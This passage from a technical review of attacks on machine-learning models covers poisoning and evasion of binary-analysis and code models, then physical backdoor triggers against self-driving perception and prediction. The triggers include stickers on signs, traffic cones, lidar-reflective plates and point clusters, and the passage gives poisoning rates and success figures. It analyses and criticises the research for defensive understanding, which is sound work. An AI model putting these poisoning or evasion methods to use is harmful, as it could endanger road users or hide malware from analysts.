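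A poisoner could try to raise this ratio on purpose. Take an invented training set of one million functions, of which 100,000 have an integer as their third argument. Suppose a rare instruction occurs in 10 of these and 90 of the others, so $R$ is 1. If an attacker contributes 500 functions that contain the instruction and really do have such an argument, then

$$R = \frac{510 / 100{,}500}{90 / 900{,}000} \approx 51.$$

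The poisoning rate is only 0.05%, and every label is correct. If the instruction had been 100 times as common to begin with, the same 500 functions would raise $R$ only to about 1.5. Poisoning a rare pattern therefore takes far fewer samples, as it did in malware detectors. However, a model may not learn to rely on the instruction if it can already predict the poisoned functions correctly from other evidence.

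Bundt and colleagues found weaknesses in XDA and DeepDi with a simpler method. They compiled the same programs with many compilers and settings, looked for ordinary instruction sequences that made the models miss a function or report one that wasn't there, and used those sequences to cause errors deliberately. They did this without knowing the models' internals, just by submitting programs and observing the results. They argue that such models mostly learn the surface patterns of code instead of what it does, and recommend treating them with the same scepticism as old antivirus signatures.

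This is a fair criticism of the models Bundt and colleagues tested. Training on more compiler settings would probably remove some of the errors, but they doubt that any data set could cover every combination.

### Evading similarity search

Attackers can change a program's code in many ways without changing what it does. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of change on six similarity models. They made 9,565 altered versions of 620 programs and measured how often the models still matched functions with their originals.

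The results depended mainly on what information each model used. When the researchers moved blocks of code around within functions, the recall of BinShot, a transformer that reads instructions in the order they appear in the file, fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. The recall of Genius, which uses the control-flow graph, fell only from 95.2% to 90.7%, because moving the blocks doesn't change the order in which they can run. But when the researchers disguised the control flow, Genius lost 67 percentage points of recall, while BinShot was relatively robust. An attacker who knows roughly how a model works can therefore choose a change that is likely to mislead it. Without that knowledge, an attacker can combine several changes, since every model did much worse when the researchers applied three kinds of obfuscation together.

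Some of these changes are also made for innocent reasons. Companies obfuscate their programs to protect trade secrets, so a firmware maker could hide an old vulnerability from a similarity search without meaning to.

Making two different functions look alike is usually harder than making matching ones look different. An attacker might do it to disguise malware as a familiar harmless function. Uhm and colleagues added instructions that the program always skipped, choosing them one at a time to bring BinShot's score closer to that of a chosen target. With at most 20 added instructions, the attack succeeded between 61% and 98% of the time, depending on the target. With up to 100, it succeeded at least 98.9% of the time for each of the ten targets.

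The paper says these changes transfer strongly between similar models, but the effect it measured was weaker than that suggests. Trex, the other transformer in the tests, was still right about 86% of the time on average on examples designed for BinShot. The other models mostly did better, although one fell to 56% for one target.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked on the same problem in *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models*. They note that an earlier attack hid matching functions 97.04% of the time but made a function resemble chosen, unrelated ones only 45.4% of the time. To improve on this, they used explanation software, similar to SHAP, to find the instructions most worth changing. They report higher success rates than earlier attacks in almost all their tests, and instruction selection up to 12.7 times faster. The attacker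 had to know the model's type and which features it used, and could query it as often as necessary.

### How little poisoning has been tested

None of the attacks above changes the training data. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, lists AdvBinSD (2023) as a data poisoning attack on a recurrent network for binary code similarity. It also lists LateBA (2024), a poisoning attack on a transformer for "deep bug search", which may involve compiled code too. Most of the better-known poisoning attacks in the review target models that complete, search or summarise source code. One or two experiments on binaries are far too few to establish what poisoning rate an attacker would need, which tasks are most vulnerable, or whether a trigger would survive different compilers.

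Zhang and colleagues studied clean models because trusted parties usually train the models used in security. But a trustworthy company can still download a poisoned project.

The closest evidence comes from source code. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* reports that 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 (about 0.004%) were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that describes what code does, and that a common defence removed none of them. Naming a binary function is a similar task, so a few poisoned functions might be enough there too. However, a source-code model receives the attacker's trigger exactly as written, while a binary-analysis model receives only what remains of it after compilation.

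Attackers may also have little reason to poison these models yet. Evasion already works well, needs no access to the training data, and takes effect immediately. Poisoning could become more attractive if developers trained their models to resist known evasion methods, or if vendors limited how often outsiders could query the models. A poisoner would choose the trigger in advance and wouldn't need to search the finished model for a weakness.

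### What an analyst could miss

An error harms the analyst in much the same way whether a natural weakness, evasion or poisoning caused it. In a similarity search, the worst error is a missed vulnerability. The company that searched its router's firmware believes the router is safe and doesn't fix it, while an attacker who knows about the vulnerability can still exploit it. Poisoning could make this worse by causing the same error in every search that involves the trigger, including searches by other companies using the same model.

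Errors in finding functions are harder to notice, because a function the tool misses may never appear in the list the analyst works from. Bundt and colleagues warn that such gaps could help malware escape detection, and that too many false functions could tire analysts until they stop using the tool.

A wrong name can hide a function from an analyst even when the tools have found it. A large program may have thousands of functions, and an analyst short of time will start with those whose names suggest network traffic, encryption or passwords. Zhang and colleagues tried to make two name-prediction models label functions as "init", short for initialisation, the routine setup that nearly every program does. They succeeded 86% of the time on one model and 94% on the other, using seven trigger instructions. They warn that false names could lead analysts to overlook critical parts of an attack.

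Careful analysts might not trust these models much. Before any attack, In-nomine scored only 34%, even though Zhang and colleagues counted a name as correct if it got more than 5% of the word pieces right. The risk will probably grow as the models improve, because people will have better reasons to trust them. An agent that summarises thousands of functions may also use a wrong name or description in its verdict before anyone has looked at the code.

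## How neural networks drive a car

A self-driving car has to make a chain of judgements many times a second as its surroundings change, whereas a malware detector makes one judgement about each file. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and a cyclist ahead is approaching a parked van.

### From sensors to steering

The car first measures its surroundings. Cameras show colours, signs and fine detail, but software has to estimate distances from the picture. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. If a reflection returns after time $t$, the object is at distance $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, so a delay of 200 nanoseconds means 30 metres. Bad weather can disturb lidar. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) explains that radar copes better with rain and fog but gives a much coarser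 picture.

A detection network turns these measurements into a list of objects, each with a class such as "cyclist" and a box around its position. Some detectors first look for regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. Others predict the classes and boxes in one step, which takes less computing. Other outputs mark lanes, road edges and traffic lights. Tracking software then works out a cyclist's speed and direction by linking the cyclist's positions over time.

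Next, the car predicts what the cyclist will do. They might wait behind the van or swing out around it, so a prediction network estimates the probability of several possible futures. In slides on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describes a 2023 system called MotionLM that treats a path as a sentence whose words are small movements. Like a language model, it predicts each step from the earlier ones:

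$$P(a_1, \dots, a_T \mid s) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, s),$$

where $s$ is the scene and $a_t$ contains the movements of all the modelled road users at step $t$. One driver's movement can therefore depend on what another did a moment earlier.

The planner compares paths the car could take. A simple planner chooses the path $\tau$ with the lowest expected cost,

$$\tau^{\star} = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_k p_k \, C(\tau, s_k),$$

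where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of future $s_k$ and $C$ is a penalty for collisions, discomfort and delay. To use invented numbers, suppose that overtaking costs 100 if the cyclist swings out and nothing otherwise, while slowing down always costs 5. The planner slows down if the probability of the cyclist swinging out is above 5%. If a faulty prediction network lowers its estimate from 10% to 2%, the car will overtake, even though the planner works perfectly.

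Finally, a controller converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking, and corrects the car when it drifts off course. Engineers can base much of this step on the physics of the vehicle. The cycle then repeats with new measurements.

### End-to-end networks

In a modular system, separate models carry out these steps and engineers decide what each one passes to the next. If the detector reports only the cyclist's position and speed, the planner can't know that the cyclist was looking over their shoulder. End-to-end training lets the network learn what to pass on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, write such a network as

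$$f_\theta(x) = f^{3}\Big(\big\{ f^{2k}\big(\{ f^{1m}(x) \}_{m=1}^{M}\big) \big\}_{k=1}^{K}\Big),$$

where $x$ is the sensor data, the $f^{1m}$ are perception modules, the $f^{2k}$ are prediction modules and $f^3$ is the planner. UniAD, a well-known research network, has two perception modules, two prediction modules and a planner. Training adds up the losses of all the modules and adjusts them together, so a mistake in the final path can change how the first module interprets an image. A poisoned example of driving could therefore alter perception as well as planning.

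"End-to-end" describes this way of training, so the network can still have separate parts. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov made this point in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), a conference talk by the company's head of AI, describes a more unified design. One large network takes in camera video, maps, navigation instructions, audio and the car's own motion, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy argues that engineers can't write rules for everything people want from a driver. For example, a rule would normally forbid entering the oncoming lane, but if that lane is empty, entering it may be better than driving through a deep puddle.

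Elluswamy also explains that this is hard to learn because many accidental patterns could seem to explain an action when, in his illustration, the network reduces roughly two billion pieces of input to two outputs. It might learn to brake when tree branches shake. A poisoner would try to create a false connection like this deliberately.

Developers have two main ways to teach a network to make driving decisions. In imitation learning, the training set labels each situation with what a human driver did. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Outsiders who drive the recorded cars could influence imitation learning directly, but to influence reinforcement learning they would have to affect the simulated situations or the rewards.

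### Vision-language models

Some situations are too rare for a network to learn from driving data alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, may have learned from other data that cars should stay away from fires.

Such a model can choose the path itself or advise another network. Waymo's EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini, chose the path itself. According to Understanding AI, the researchers found that EMMA reasoned poorly about space and needed too much computing to be practical.

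In Waymo's commercial cars, a vision-language model informs driving decisions but does not directly control the car. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned lists of numbers. The vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets the camera images more slowly. A third network, the world decoder, uses both results to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness.

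Vision-language-action models go further and produce driving actions. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) describes them as an emerging approach. The difference matters for security because the world decoder might override bad advice, but an error in a model that drives directly changes the car's path.

### World models

A world model predicts what the sensors would show after the car takes an action. Elluswamy points out that the same recordings can train both the driving network $\pi$ and the world model $W$, with the inputs and outputs rearranged:

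$$a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the recent sensor data and $a_t$ is the action. Running the two in turn creates a closed-loop test, in which the driving network's actions change its next input. In an open-loop test, the network receives a fixed recording, so the other traffic doesn't react to its actions.

Tesla has used this method to replay a night-time scene in which a car running an earlier version of its software came too close to someone walking a dog and the driver intervened. In the simulation, the car left more room with newer software.

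Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. The world model produces both camera and lidar data, and it can simulate things the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected.

Companies use these simulators for training as well as testing. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) used real driving data to train a driving network inside a simulator. They tried two versions of the simulator, one of which was a learned world model. A network trained this way can learn the simulator's errors. If the same recordings train both the simulator and the driving network, as at Tesla, poisoned recordings might also distort the simulated tests meant to reveal the network's faults.

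### Which designs are in service

In the industry's standard classification, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a person watches and stays ready to take over. A Level 4 system drives without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest Level 4 service in the United States. In early October 2026 it had over 4,000 driverless vehicles there and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). State records listed 1,154 of its vehicles as authorised for commercial use in Texas. Waymo has disclosed the three-part design described above and says that its cars run smaller "student" networks trained to reproduce the results of larger "teacher" networks. It has revealed less about how the networks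 represent each object. Understanding AI suspects that they use a method like one in a 2024 Waymo paper, in which the network learns which features of an object to record.

Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla had supplied its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that drivers must actively supervise the system and that it doesn't make the car autonomous. Tesla also runs driverless taxis. By early October, Texas had authorised 420 Tesla Model Y cars and 169 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla extended the Cybercab service from Austin to Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

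Tesla has driven far fewer driverless miles than Waymo. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026) reports that Tesla's taxis had covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, and that those in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers. Waymo had passed 270 million driverless miles by the end of July. Tesla's supervised cars have driven more than 10 billion miles, but Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* notes that results with a safety driver don't necessarily predict results without one. In his talk, Elluswamy described Tesla's general approach but warned that his figures for the network's input did not describe its exact configuration.

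In China, Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange filing, reports a fleet of 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September. All three models in its latest generation were in fully driverless commercial service. Pony AI says its system first learns basic driving skills, then improves through reinforcement learning in simulation to get beyond the limits of human driving data. This explains how the company trains the network, but not whether its structure resembles Waymo's or Tesla's.

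Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October, including those where it was only testing. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on the company's results, gives a total of over 390 million autonomous kilometres. That figure may include trips with a safety driver, and it isn't evidence of how the network is designed.

### Where the training data come from

Company fleets supply much of the training data. Waymo's software flags poor driving in the company's recordings, labels the relevant data automatically and uses it to retrain the networks. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but now has far more from driverless cars. Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati, and software selects the most useful parts.

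Someone who stages a scene on a public road can't make the company keep the recording, but developers look for unusual events, which could make it more likely to be selected. A day's recordings total five hundred years, or about 4.4 million hours, so a one-minute scene would be a negligible share of them. If the software kept one hour in 10,000 (an invented figure), including the scene, the scene's share would rise to about 0.004%.

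Tesla owners have more influence than passers-by because they also control how the recorded car drives. If Tesla uses their driving for imitation learning, a group of owners could repeatedly demonstrate the same wrong action. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities to find problems. False complaints might draw attention to recordings an attacker chose, but would not change the sensor data.

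Companies can label recordings with software or pay people to do it, sometimes through contractors. Waymo describes automatic labelling but doesn't say how much labelling people still do by hand. A contractor's employee could change labels directly. An outsider would have to create a scene that the automatic labelling software misreads, and the software could then repeat the mistake wherever a similar object appeared.

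Outsiders usually have little direct access to a company's simulations. However, a world model may have learned from strangers' videos, and any outside dashcam footage the company converts into simulations could include a staged scene. Research simulators are often open-source projects, so outsiders can propose changes to them.

Researchers also depend on public data sets such as nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used it to test several end-to-end networks. An outsider can't easily add scenes to the official version, but could distribute an altered copy or publish a network trained on one. Both are a greater risk for researchers and small developers than for companies with their own fleets.

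Pretrained models may give the most people a chance to poison the system, since developers often train them on material from the internet. Waymo's system draws on knowledge from outside its fleet through Gemini and Genie 3, so someone who published poisoned images or videos might affect it without going near a car. The poison would still have to survive further training on Waymo's data. It might also disappear when a student network learned from its teacher, particularly if the trigger never appeared in the examples used for that training.

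### Safeguards inside the vehicle

A wrong output doesn't always cause a crash. If a camera network fails to detect a stopped car, lidar may still measure a solid object there, and radar may also detect it. Waymo treats its detailed maps as another input, so a stop sign stored in the map could make up for one that the cameras missed.

This protection depends on how the system combines data from its sensors. If separate networks analyse camera and lidar data, a rule can make the car slow down whenever either finds an obstacle. If a single network receives all the data, training determines how much it relies on each sensor. Poisoned training data could then teach the network to ignore accurate lidar measurements when the trigger appears in the camera image.

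Tracking over time corrects brief mistakes. If a detector missed an object in 10% of frames, and each miss were independent, the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames would be one in ten billion. But misses with a shared cause are not independent. A trigger attached to the object, for example, could stay in view and cause a miss in every frame.

Waymo also has a validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject a dangerous one. The company calls this layer independent, but it also says in its 2025 account that the main network supplies signals for validation. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer also examines the sensor data directly. If it relied on the main network's list of objects, it could reject a path through a detected pedestrian but not through one the network had missed.

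Automatic emergency braking can use a simpler rule. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at rate $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ of road to stop. At 13.9 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 12 metres. If an obstacle is 20 metres ahead, the car has to start braking within 8 metres, or about 0.6 seconds. The rule is the same for any obstacle, but a sensor or network still has to detect it.

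Other safeguards deal with equipment failures. Tesla's cars have two computer chips with separate power supplies. The chips check each other's results, and one can take over if the other fails. But Elluswamy says that each runs a copy of the neural networks, so a backdoor learned in training would be in both copies. Waymo (2020) listed a fallback that brings the car to a safe stop. This helps when the system recognises a fault, but a backdoored network could produce a confident wrong answer while all the equipment worked normally.

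In a supervised car, the driver is the last safeguard. They can brake or take the wheel if they notice the mistake in time, although they have little reason to stay alert when the system rarely fails. A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over in this way.

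## Backdoors in a car's perception

For one test in *BadNets*, an early backdoor study, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find road signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They added copies of training images with a small trigger pasted onto the sign, and labelled the triggered stop signs as speed limits.

The original data set had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The networks poisoned with the square, bomb and flower classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed limits, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. The bomb network had a larger drop on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful customer would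 probably notice.

The attacker in this experiment ran the whole training process and could change its settings, which is more control than a data poisoner has. Gu and colleagues give no poisoning rate for the signs. Their 10% figure comes from a separate experiment on handwritten digits.

Nearly all of the sign tests were digital. For a physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but the test used a single image and no moving car. The network is also nine years old. More recently, *FIGhost* (2025) physically tested fluorescent-ink triggers on sign detectors and on vision-language models that identify the sign and recommend what the vehicle should do.

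### What a physical trigger must survive

A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, and the trigger looks different each time. Distance matters most for a small trigger. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ covers about

$$p = \frac{f w}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 1,000. A sticky note 7.6 cm wide covers nearly eight pixels at 10 metres, but only about two at 32 metres, where a 75 cm stop sign still covers 23. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop. It might therefore recognise the sign and start braking before the camera could make out the note.

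The viewing angle changes too. Gu and colleagues scaled their triggers to fit each sign but couldn't tilt them to match, because the data didn't record the angle. Shade, rain and headlights alter a trigger's colours, and the car's motion can blur it.

The trigger also has to work in enough consecutive frames, since tracking software can correct a few isolated errors. A success rate measured on separate images doesn't show whether the trigger will do this. A rate of 90% could mean that it fails in one frame in ten throughout the car's approach, or in every frame beyond a certain distance. In the second case, the car might respond correctly before the backdoor had any effect.

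*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticises earlier attacks on object detectors for working well only in the digital world. Its own method varies the size of the trigger with the size of the object in the image, to imitate distance. Even so, the best evidence would be how far a moving car departs from its proper path when it meets the trigger. (The trigger can also be another vehicle's movement, but the ones here are all marks or objects.)

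### Traffic cones and lane markings

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) came closer to that kind of evidence. Their trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one lying beside it, in the next lane near the boundary. Cones look normal on a road, but the researchers couldn't find this arrangement in common driving data sets. A more common trigger, such as a single cone, would activate the backdoor by accident and might reveal it.

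A lane detector outputs points along the lane boundaries instead of a class, so a false label is a line in the wrong place. In the altered-label attack, Han and colleagues digitally inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of 3,626 training images, a poisoning rate of 0.6% to 2.8%. They then redrew a boundary so that it led into the next lane.

Their second attack hides the false label from anyone who inspects the images. Developers usually shrink images before training. Shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height leaves one pixel for every 16, and common methods calculate that pixel from only a few of the originals. An attacker who alters those few can control the small image while barely changing the large one. The full-size image might show a correctly annotated right-hand bend. After shrinking, it shows a left-hand bend with the two cones but still has the right-hand annotation.

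Han and colleagues call this a clean-annotation attack, but the label is correct only for the image a reviewer would check. The network trains on a different image, for which the label is false. The attacker has to know how the developers shrink their images. That may not be hard, since 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors the researchers examined used one of two methods.

They measured the effect as the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction implied by the detected lane. The table gives the average angle in degrees on 50 test images with the cones digitally added. For the hidden attack, they combined 100 images of left-hand bends with 100 of right-hand bends, so the poisoning rate was presumably about 2.8% for each direction.

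| Network and method | No poison | 20 images, altered labels | 100 images, altered labels | Hidden attack, left bend read as right | Hidden attack, right bend read as left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN, classifies each pixel | 1.2 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 34.9 |
| LaneATT, adjusts preset lines | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| UltraFast, picks a position in each row | 0.8 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
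| PolyLaneNet, fits a curve | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.3 |

Twenty poisoned images did nearly as much damage as 100. The cones barely affected the unpoisoned networks, so the errors came from poisoning rather than evasion. On images without cones, the poisoned networks were about as accurate as the unpoisoned ones.

An error on a still image isn't enough to work out how far a real car would go off course. A car that followed a 20-degree error for 10 metres would end up about 3.6 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane. But a real car detects the lane again many times a second, and as it turns, the cones move across the image and may no longer be in the position the trigger requires.

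Han and colleagues therefore put real cones in front of two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one test of the hidden attack, the poisoned model classified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, so the small vehicle turned left and hit the trees beside the road. However, the researchers present the road tests as example images and videos, without a count of trials or measurements of the vehicles' paths, so they give no success rate for a moving vehicle.

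Later work suggests that this kind of trigger is fragile. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) that existing lane backdoors had limited success when the viewpoint, weather or light changed. Their own trigger has no fixed shape and can be spots of mud on the road or the camera lens. Its success rate was on average 25.15% higher than those of the attacks they compared it with. However, real mud might activate the backdoor before the attacker wants it to.

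### Triggers in a point cloud

Lidar produces a point cloud, a list of points $(x, y, z, r)$ that gives the position of each reflection and its strength, $r$. A full driving scene contains around 100,000 points in no particular order, with empty space between them. Some networks process the points directly. Others divide the scene into small boxes, called voxels, or vertical columns, called pillars. Pillars turn the scene into something like an overhead picture.

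A lidar trigger is an object that adds an unusual cluster of points or reflects the laser unusually strongly. Small triggers are difficult to use because the number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. A plate that returns 24 points at 10 metres would return about six at 20 metres and one or two at 40. Early attackers therefore used large objects. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 attack in which the triggers on a car's roof were a cargo bag 1.1 metres long and an exercise ball 80 cm across.

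Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, made the trigger smaller by coating it with titanium dioxide paint. The paint scatters laser light widely, so some returns to the sensor from almost any angle, whereas polished metal reflects most of the light in one direction, usually away from the sensor. The researchers painted an 8-by-12-inch metal plate, disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign and placed it in a car's rear window.

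The researchers poisoned the training data digitally by adding a simulated plate to 15% of the 3,712 training scenes from KITTI, a public driving data set, and shrinking or deleting the labeled box around the car. The simulation imitated the paint's reflectivity and gave the plate fewer points at longer distances. They then tested the trained networks on recordings of the real plate. The attack success rate for shrinking the box was between 90.2% and 94.0% on three lidar networks. On one of them, VoxelNet, it was 70% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

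The attack succeeded on all close and distant recordings but on only 80% of those at medium distance. This drop has no obvious physical cause and may reflect small samples. The researchers collected about 500 recordings, but several of their percentages match counts out of 49 (93.87% is 46 out of 49), so each result may rest on only about 50 recordings. They assessed each recording separately and did not measure any vehicle's motion.

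*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes a clean-label attack. The attacker adds a cluster of points to correctly labelled cars, so the network learns to associate the cluster with cars. After training, the attacker places the same cluster on a pedestrian or cyclist. Parsons and Li optimised the cluster's shape on a substitute network and added it digitally to 16 of 3,260 training scenes, a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

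With the trigger, PointPillars, a pillar-based network, detected a car in place of the pedestrian or cyclist 73% of the time and missed them entirely another 26% of the time. A cluster of randomly placed points, used in the same way, was just as disruptive: the network detected a car 42% of the time and missed the person the other 58%. Optimising the cluster mainly made the network more likely to detect a car instead of nothing.

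It is also unclear how much of this disruption came from poisoning. The attack covers a person with 1,000 extra points, which might confuse an unpoisoned detector too. Parsons and Li report no test of a clean detector on the same triggered scenes, so some of their successes may be evasion. They also counted detections with confidence scores as low as 0.1. On SECOND, a voxel-based network, the random cluster still produced more cars than the optimised one (56.5% against 47.5%) after they raised the poisoning rate to 10% and relaxed their criteria. The optimised cluster did better only when they required a score of at least 0.5 (25.5% against 8.0%).

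All of these tests were digital and used single scenes, without a moving vehicle. The successful cluster was about two metres across, and smaller ones rarely caused a person to be identified as a car. Parsons and Li show how someone might build a trigger from small reflectors and attach it to a bicycle, but they have not yet built or tested one. Their design is also only 40 cm across and is meant to hide the cyclist from detection.

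### Why augmentation doesn't remove the pattern

Developers often augment their training data with altered copies, for example by randomly rotating or resizing point clouds. One might expect this to destroy a trigger. But rotating and scaling a whole cloud moves each point $u_i$ to $sRu_i$, where $R$ is the rotation and $s$ the scale, and

$$\lVert sRu_i - sRu_j \rVert = s\,\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert.$$

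Scaling changes every distance in the same proportion, so the trigger keeps its shape and its place on the object. Each altered copy also still pairs the trigger with the attacker's chosen label. Augmentation may help the attacker, because the network learns to recognise the trigger from more angles and at more sizes. This is partly why Parsons and Li rotated their cluster with each car.

Digital experiments on classifiers of single objects support this explanation. In *PointBA* (2021), scaling lowered the success rate of triggers by less than 5%, and rotation lowered it by less than 10% for triggers made of added points. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) found success rates between 96% and almost 100% under random scaling.

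Random rotation does work when the trigger is a rotation. If the attacker teaches the network that objects turned by a certain angle belong to one class, random rotation turns many clean objects by the same angle and keeps their correct labels, so the angle no longer predicts the class. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) avoids this by bending the object's shape in ways rotation can't reproduce or undo.

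In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of augmentation, using a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Some researchers had suggested that such a network would reproduce the common, harmless features of a data set and leave out the poison.

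Lazrag and colleagues randomly removed half the points from up to 40% of the training shapes in one of two classes, and left the labels correct. They trained one classifier directly on these shapes. For a second, they trained the generative network on the poisoned shapes and used its output as the training data for the poisoned class. At the highest poisoning rate, the first classifier missed additional objects equal to 5.8% of the 600-shape test set, and the second missed 17.6%. The second figure is about 106 of the 300 test shapes in the poisoned class, or more than a third. The generative network had probably learned to reproduce the damage and spread it to more examples.

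This is a good reason not to rely on generated data to clean a poisoned set. It is weak evidence about backdoors in cars, because the attack had no trigger and the shapes were computer-designed objects from a public collection, not lidar scans of roads. Lazrag and colleagues also estimate a 13% impact on a vehicle's decision-making, but the figure comes from a model of how faults spread, with some of the probabilities set by hand. They did not test a vehicle or study rotation or scaling.

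### Cameras and lidar together

Combining sensors can weaken a trigger that affects only one of them. In a common design, software projects the lidar points onto the camera image and gives each point the image features found there. If 20,000 points fall on an image of 500,000 pixels, a sticker covering 400 pixels receives about 16 points on average, and they land in different places in each frame. In the BadFusion study, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that this made ordinary camera triggers too sparse and inconsistent to work well. They got around the problem by placing a sticker where the lidar points were densest and making it nearly uniform in colour, so that it looked much the same wherever the points landed.

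MOBA instead added the simulated plate to the lidar data, left the training images unchanged, and then tested the real plate on MVX-Net, which combines lidar and camera data. At a poisoning rate of 15%, the attack had a 95.9% success rate at shrinking the car's bounding box, compared with 63.3% for the paper's adaptation of BadFusion. The success rate depended on the plate's material, with copper reaching only 78% and aluminium 37%. These tests again used separate recordings, and nobody measured a vehicle's response.

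Fusion seemed to make it harder to hide the car completely. Attempts to make the car disappear succeeded 58.3% of the time on MVX-Net and 95.3% on VoxelNet, which uses lidar alone. At a poisoning rate of 10%, shrinking the box succeeded 69% of the time on MVX-Net and 90% on VoxelNet. The networks differ in other ways, so the camera may not account for the whole gap.

MVX-Net is a single network, so the poisoned examples could train it to ignore a clear camera image whenever the lidar trigger was present. If either of two separate detectors could make the car slow down, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in both and find an object that triggered both at once.

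## Backdoors in prediction, planning and language-model driving

Poisoned data can also backdoor a self-driving car's prediction, planning and control systems, but the triggers differ from those in perception. A sign classifier takes one image as input, so its trigger is a mark or an object. A prediction network takes several seconds of movement, so its trigger can be a manoeuvre, such as a car pulling out at a particular moment. The trigger for a model that answers questions can include the wording of the question.

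Using a manoeuvre as the trigger avoids some of the problems of stickers and painted plates, because other cars are large and a self-driving car already has to track them from every angle and in poor light. But the attacker has to drive precisely and close to the victim, and needs a manoeuvre that other drivers seldom make by chance.

### Other cars as the trigger

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2024) used the path of the attacker's own car as a trigger. Their attack poisons a trajectory-prediction network so that it mispredicts future movement when the attacker drives in a specific way, according to *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

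The training labels for trajectory prediction are what each vehicle did next. An attacker could therefore create poisoned examples with correct labels by repeatedly driving the trigger path near a recording car and then swerving, if the developers kept those recordings. A wrong prediction affects the victim's driving only through the planner, which may leave enough room anyway, so a wrong prediction alone doesn't show that the victim would crash.

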